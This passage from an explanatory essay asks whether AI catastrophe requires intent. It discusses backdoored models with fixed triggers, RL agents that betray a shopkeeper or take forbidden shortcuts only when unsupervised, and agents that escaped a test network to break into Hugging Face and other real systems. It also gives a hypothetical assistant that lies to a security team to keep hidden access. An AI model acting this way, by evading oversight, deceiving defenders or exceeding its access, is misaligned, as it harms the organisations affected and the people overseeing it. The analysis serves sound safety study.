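The top row means that each infected agent in the connected group infects, on average, 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group. The bottom row gives the same averages for an infected agent in the isolated group. Neither group could keep the infection going alone, since 0.75 and 0.45 are both below 1. But the groups reinfect each other, and the growth per generation, which is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, is

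$$
\frac{1.20 + \sqrt{0.97}}{2} \approx 1.09.
$$

The infection would therefore grow by about 9% per generation at first. Better isolation and faster clean-up reduce the growth factor to 0.38 in the same example, so the infection dies out.

None of the conditions concerns what the model wants, and Matsuoka says the model doesn't need intent or consciousness. However, a condition can be much harder to meet without planning. For example, recovery may fail after two simple commands if the agents' credentials also control the backups, but if the backups are offline and a security team is at work, preventing recovery probably requires outwitting the team.

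Matsuoka found no public case that had completed the whole path by 5 August 2026, and no forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. Researchers have demonstrated the individual steps, but we can't infer from this how often the steps would occur together. If each of the six conditions held half the time, independently of the others, all six would hold about 1.6% of the time. If they tended to occur in the same careless organisations, all six could hold close to 50% of the time.

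### Who intends the deaths?

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which AI leads to the death of almost everyone. It first separates scenarios that involve an intent to kill from those that don't, then divides the intentional ones by whether the intent belongs to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI.

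In the unintentional scenario, robots take over most jobs and then most political power. Solar panels replace farmland because machines don't need food, and most people starve. The machines also deliberately kill some violent protesters as pests, but these are a minority of the deaths. Running the economy takes a great deal of planning, but nobody plans the extinction. The scenario is a story, so it shows that such a catastrophe is conceivable, not that it is likely.

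Another of their scenarios is closer to a fixed trigger with capable execution. Governments program red lines into fleets of military drones. The drones fight skillfully, but they attack whenever another country crosses a line, without evaluating whether attacking is wise. Each counterattack crosses another line, and leaders who try to stop the process look weak. The war spreads until it kills almost everyone.

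Critch and Tsimerman classify the drone war as intentional because it began with an intent to kill someone, even though nobody wanted it to kill everyone. They compare this to transferred intent, the legal doctrine under which a planned murder that also kills bystanders still counts as murder. Whether anyone planned the catastrophe itself is a narrower question, and in this war nobody did.

### The case for needing intention

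The LessWrong wiki entry *Treacherous Turn* defines the term much as Bostrom does, as an AI waiting to turn on humanity until it is powerful enough to do so without risk. A fixed trigger can't produce a treacherous turn in this sense, however much damage it does. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the term means and partly about which kind of system could do the most harm.

One argument for expecting strategic betrayal is that an AI with almost any long-term goal may have a reason to perform well in training, because this could protect its goal from change and give it more power later. Many different goals would therefore lead to the same good behaviour. Such an AI would also try to pass any test meant to reveal its goals, and it might undermine safety research while people still controlled it. A fixed betrayal trigger does not produce this strategic behaviour. On the other hand,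 an AI that plans betrayal has to look for chances to defect and distinguish them from traps, which could make it worse at its training tasks. Training might also change its goals however well it behaved.

Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) focuses on strategic deception because it is more goal-directed than other kinds and so, in the organisation's view, much more likely to lead to catastrophe. A politician who lies consistently to gain power and overthrow democracy is strategically deceptive, while a pathological liar who tells many people unconnected lies is not. The comparison is persuasive for harm that takes many steps, since unconnected lies rarely combine to produce a larger effect, but less so for harm that takes one step.

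Apollo Research also gives an example in which strategy makes a system safer. A deceptive model behaves well all the time because its designers' controls would certainly catch any misbehaviour. Apollo adds that this might not last, because it depends on the controls staying ahead of the model. The same controls would not deter a fixed trigger. In the invented example of the million sessions, monitoring that convinced the judging system it would be caught could reduce its 50 expected harms to zero, but the random trigger would still fire until someone found and removed the backdoor.

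Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued more directly in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) that if misaligned AI did cause human extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved, because people would simply turn off an AI that took no account of their ability to interfere. He also said he would be surprised if nobody had noticed an AI deceiving people in some less serious case first.

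This argument is narrower than it may seem. The interview covered only AI systems that try to achieve goals different from ours, which leaves out a backdoor that runs on a cue. Shah also allowed that people could lose control without any deception, by gradually handing the economy over to AI systems that run it better. The claim is also about how extinction would happen, not how likely it is. Shah's rough guess was a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people focused on the long-term future. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, Shah still did not find the arguments for expecting catastrophic misalignment persuasive enough, including one from Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that inaccurate feedback could accidentally teach AIs to deceive us.

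The expectation of earlier warnings does apply to fixed switches with random triggers. The first hundred firings will probably do little harm, so people will have plenty of warning, but there will be none if a switch fires for the first time in thousands of places at once.

### Can the switch arise without a planter?

If someone had to plant every dangerous trigger, intentional planning would always be involved. In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a treacherous turn through rewards alone. They used a small game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The AI controls Link, who collects gems for a shopkeeper in return for hearts, which are the AI's reward. The shopkeeper guards a machine that makes hearts. Halfway through the 200-step game, Link receives a bow that never misses, and the best strategy is then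 to kill the shopkeeper and use the machine. Before Link has the bow, an attack fails half the time and takes away about ten hearts.

Michaël Trazzi, who built the original version of the game, had already trained an agent that served the shopkeeper for 100 steps and then killed him. Trazzi used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. The game always began the same way, and the agent had memorised one sequence of moves. If Link started in a different place, the agent failed completely. The agent could therefore time its betrayal well without judging whether the moment was right.

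Ashcraft and colleagues placed the objects at random so that memorising a sequence would not work, and they set the rewards so that betrayal earned more than honest work once Link had the bow. They trained neural networks with a standard reinforcement learning method. The networks never learned to serve first and betray later. Once they had learned to collect gems, they stopped trying other things, so they did not discover that killing the shopkeeper earned a higher reward.

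The researchers next planted the behaviour, using the bow as the trigger. They trained each network on eight copies of the game at once. Four copies never included the bow and rewarded only gem collecting. The other four included it from the start and rewarded only killing the shopkeeper and using the machine. They also trained a network to imitate a scripted traitor. They tested each network on 100 games per condition, counting a game as a success if Link shot at the shopkeeper only when he had the bow:

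| Training | Bow from the start | No bow | Bow arrives during the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted trigger** | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| **Planted trigger, only starting positions where betrayal pays more** | 97% | 100% | 75% |
| **Imitation of a scripted traitor** | 98% | 100% | 89% |

The last column is the closest to a treacherous turn, because Link has to serve the shopkeeper first and betray him later. The two networks with planted triggers had never trained on a game in which the bow arrived partway through, yet they usually switched from serving the shopkeeper to betraying him.

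In a second game, the agent could reach its goal faster by crossing a forbidden square, but it lost points for this if a supervisor was present. When the supervisor was absent from half of the training games, agents learned to take the shortcut only when unsupervised, and they did so without error. Ashcraft and colleagues also count this as a planted trigger, but such conditions could arise without an attacker. Any training in which shortcuts raise the score and supervision is often missing could reward the same behaviour, and the resulting trigger would occur when the risk of discovery was low.

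These results suggest that reinforcement learning produces betrayal on a cue when an agent can practise betrayal and be rewarded for it. They are weaker evidence on whether betrayal can arise without practice. The networks had no knowledge beyond the game and had difficulty learning even the honest task, whereas a language model has been trained on many accounts of betrayal. Language models can also acquire a trigger by generalising from their training data, as GPT-4o did with the Python format.

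Selection can also produce a well-timed switch that nobody planned. *Treacherous turns in the wild* describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. His program measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there, so the program kept them. They did not need to understand the test, because the program deleted the fast mutants that failed to stop.

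Some people argue that behaviour of this kind could never lead to a catastrophic treacherous turn. They say an agent that learns by trial and error acquires only a deceptive policy, a rule for what to do in situations like those it has met. Without the concept of deception, it couldn't work out how to mislead people in a new situation. An AI learning to take over the world by trial and error would first have to try and fail, and people would presumably notice.

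This argument works for a system that learns when and how to do harm through the same trial and error. A backdoored language model, by contrast, can get its skill from general training, so it would not have to practise a catastrophe beforehand. However, evidence that a simple trigger can activate all of that skill is still limited.

### One act across many copies

When many copies of a system do the same thing at once, a simple act can cause damage that no single copy could. Suppose that 10,000 companies each use an agent that can delete their files. If each agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so on any day, about 10 companies will lose their files each day, and 50 will almost never lose them on the same day. If the agents instead share a trigger that appears on one day in 1,000, the average is still 10 companies a day, but all 10,000 lose their files on the same day. Companies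 that could otherwise have helped each other, or hired the same few recovery specialists in turn, would all need help at once.

One memorised command would be enough, like the one that Syros and colleagues taught their coding agents, so the agents would not need means-end planning, in which a system chooses actions for their expected results. The trigger could be equally simple, such as a date, which every copy would reach on the same day, or a new text format, which an update to widely used software could introduce to thousands of agents.

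An attacker can use an AI system to do harm without the system itself intending any, as an incident that Matsuoka describes illustrates. In July 2025, an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add an instruction to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, directing it to delete users' local files and cloud resources. Amazon then distributed the instruction in an official release, but a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running.

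In another incident, in November 2025, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud 2.0 compromised 796 software packages, which together had more than 20 million downloads a week. It didn't involve an AI model. The program stole credentials, and if it could neither spread nor send out what it had stolen, it was designed to destroy the user's files. Both the trigger for that last step and the way the program carried it out were fixed in advance, though the analysis that Matsuoka cites does not show how many computers had their files destroyed.

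A single act becomes a catastrophe only if recovery fails. If a company keeps offline copies of its files, mass deletion may disrupt its work for only a week or so. Destroying those copies too would usually take planning, either by the attacker in advance or by the agents after the trigger. That planning is unnecessary if the company has already given its agents control of the backups.

A catastrophe of this kind could therefore happen without anyone planning it, but only if a widely used model had an accidental trigger that led to a destructive act, and the trigger reached many copies that had broad authority and exposed backups. The accidental triggers found so far mostly produce hostile or harmful answers. A planted trigger requires fewer coincidences because a human attacker does the planning and can choose a destructive act and a cue that many agents will encounter.

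### A campaign against people who respond

A long attack is different because people respond while it is going on by cancelling passwords, disconnecting computers and restoring what the attacker has destroyed. An agent that can only follow a fixed sequence will stop at the first surprise, as the shopping agents with a chain of triggers did when a cue was missing. To continue, an agent has to find another way to reach the same result, so the execution needs means-end planning.

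The strongest public evidence that an AI agent can keep an attack going comes from July 2026. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could break into computer systems, using a set of challenges called ExploitGym. According to Matsuoka, the models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of the test network and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. When one channel for sending commands or data failed, the agent used another, and no person directed the individual steps.

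The agent clearly planned, but this does not mean it intended to betray anyone. The customer data it accessed consisted of some search records and five datasets that seemed related to the challenges. It ran destructive cloud commands only in a mode that reports what a command would do without carrying it out. OpenAI described the agent's behaviour as extreme pursuit of a narrow goal. If the agent had already had the solutions to the challenges, it would probably have had no reason to break in. It seems to have broken in to complete the task its developers had set, and there was no hidden trigger.

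A review by Anthropic, which Matsuoka also describes, shows that planning can look much the same whether or not a model understands the harm. Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had wrongly been told that they had no internet access, and at first they took the real systems for simulated ones. An older model continued after seeing evidence that its target was real, while Anthropic's latest model stopped once it realised this. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour.

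These cases also show why a long campaign would probably need deception. If each of 17,600 actions had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of alerting someone, the whole campaign would go unnoticed about 17% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, it would almost never go unnoticed. An attacker can try to finish before anyone reacts. Otherwise, it has to make each action less suspicious, which usually means considering what the defenders know and expect. The essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* argues more generally that an AI trying to do almost anything among people will do better if it is willing to deceive them in some situations.

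An attack needs less deception when its targets don't respond. Matsuoka describes 15 experiments, each lasting a week, with a self-copying program that used a language model to plan its attacks. On an isolated network of 33 deliberately vulnerable computers, it copied itself to 20.4 of them on average. It also exploited flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. The researchers did not try to make it stealthy, so the experiments show that a model can plan how to spread but not that it could do so while people were trying to stop it.

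A fixed trigger could start either kind of campaign. Suppose the coding assistant that reacts to the name Larkspur was backdoored to give an attacker a month of access to a company's systems. Once the name appears, the assistant creates a hidden account. When the security team closes it, the assistant creates another and tells the team that the first was left over from a test. If the assistant chose that lie to keep the attacker's access, it now has an intention.

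But this intention might have begun only when the trigger appeared. A sustained campaign therefore requires planning, and probably strategic deception, after the trigger appears, but not an earlier intention to betray. An investigator who looked for a secret plan before then might correctly conclude that the assistant had none, and the company would still be in danger.
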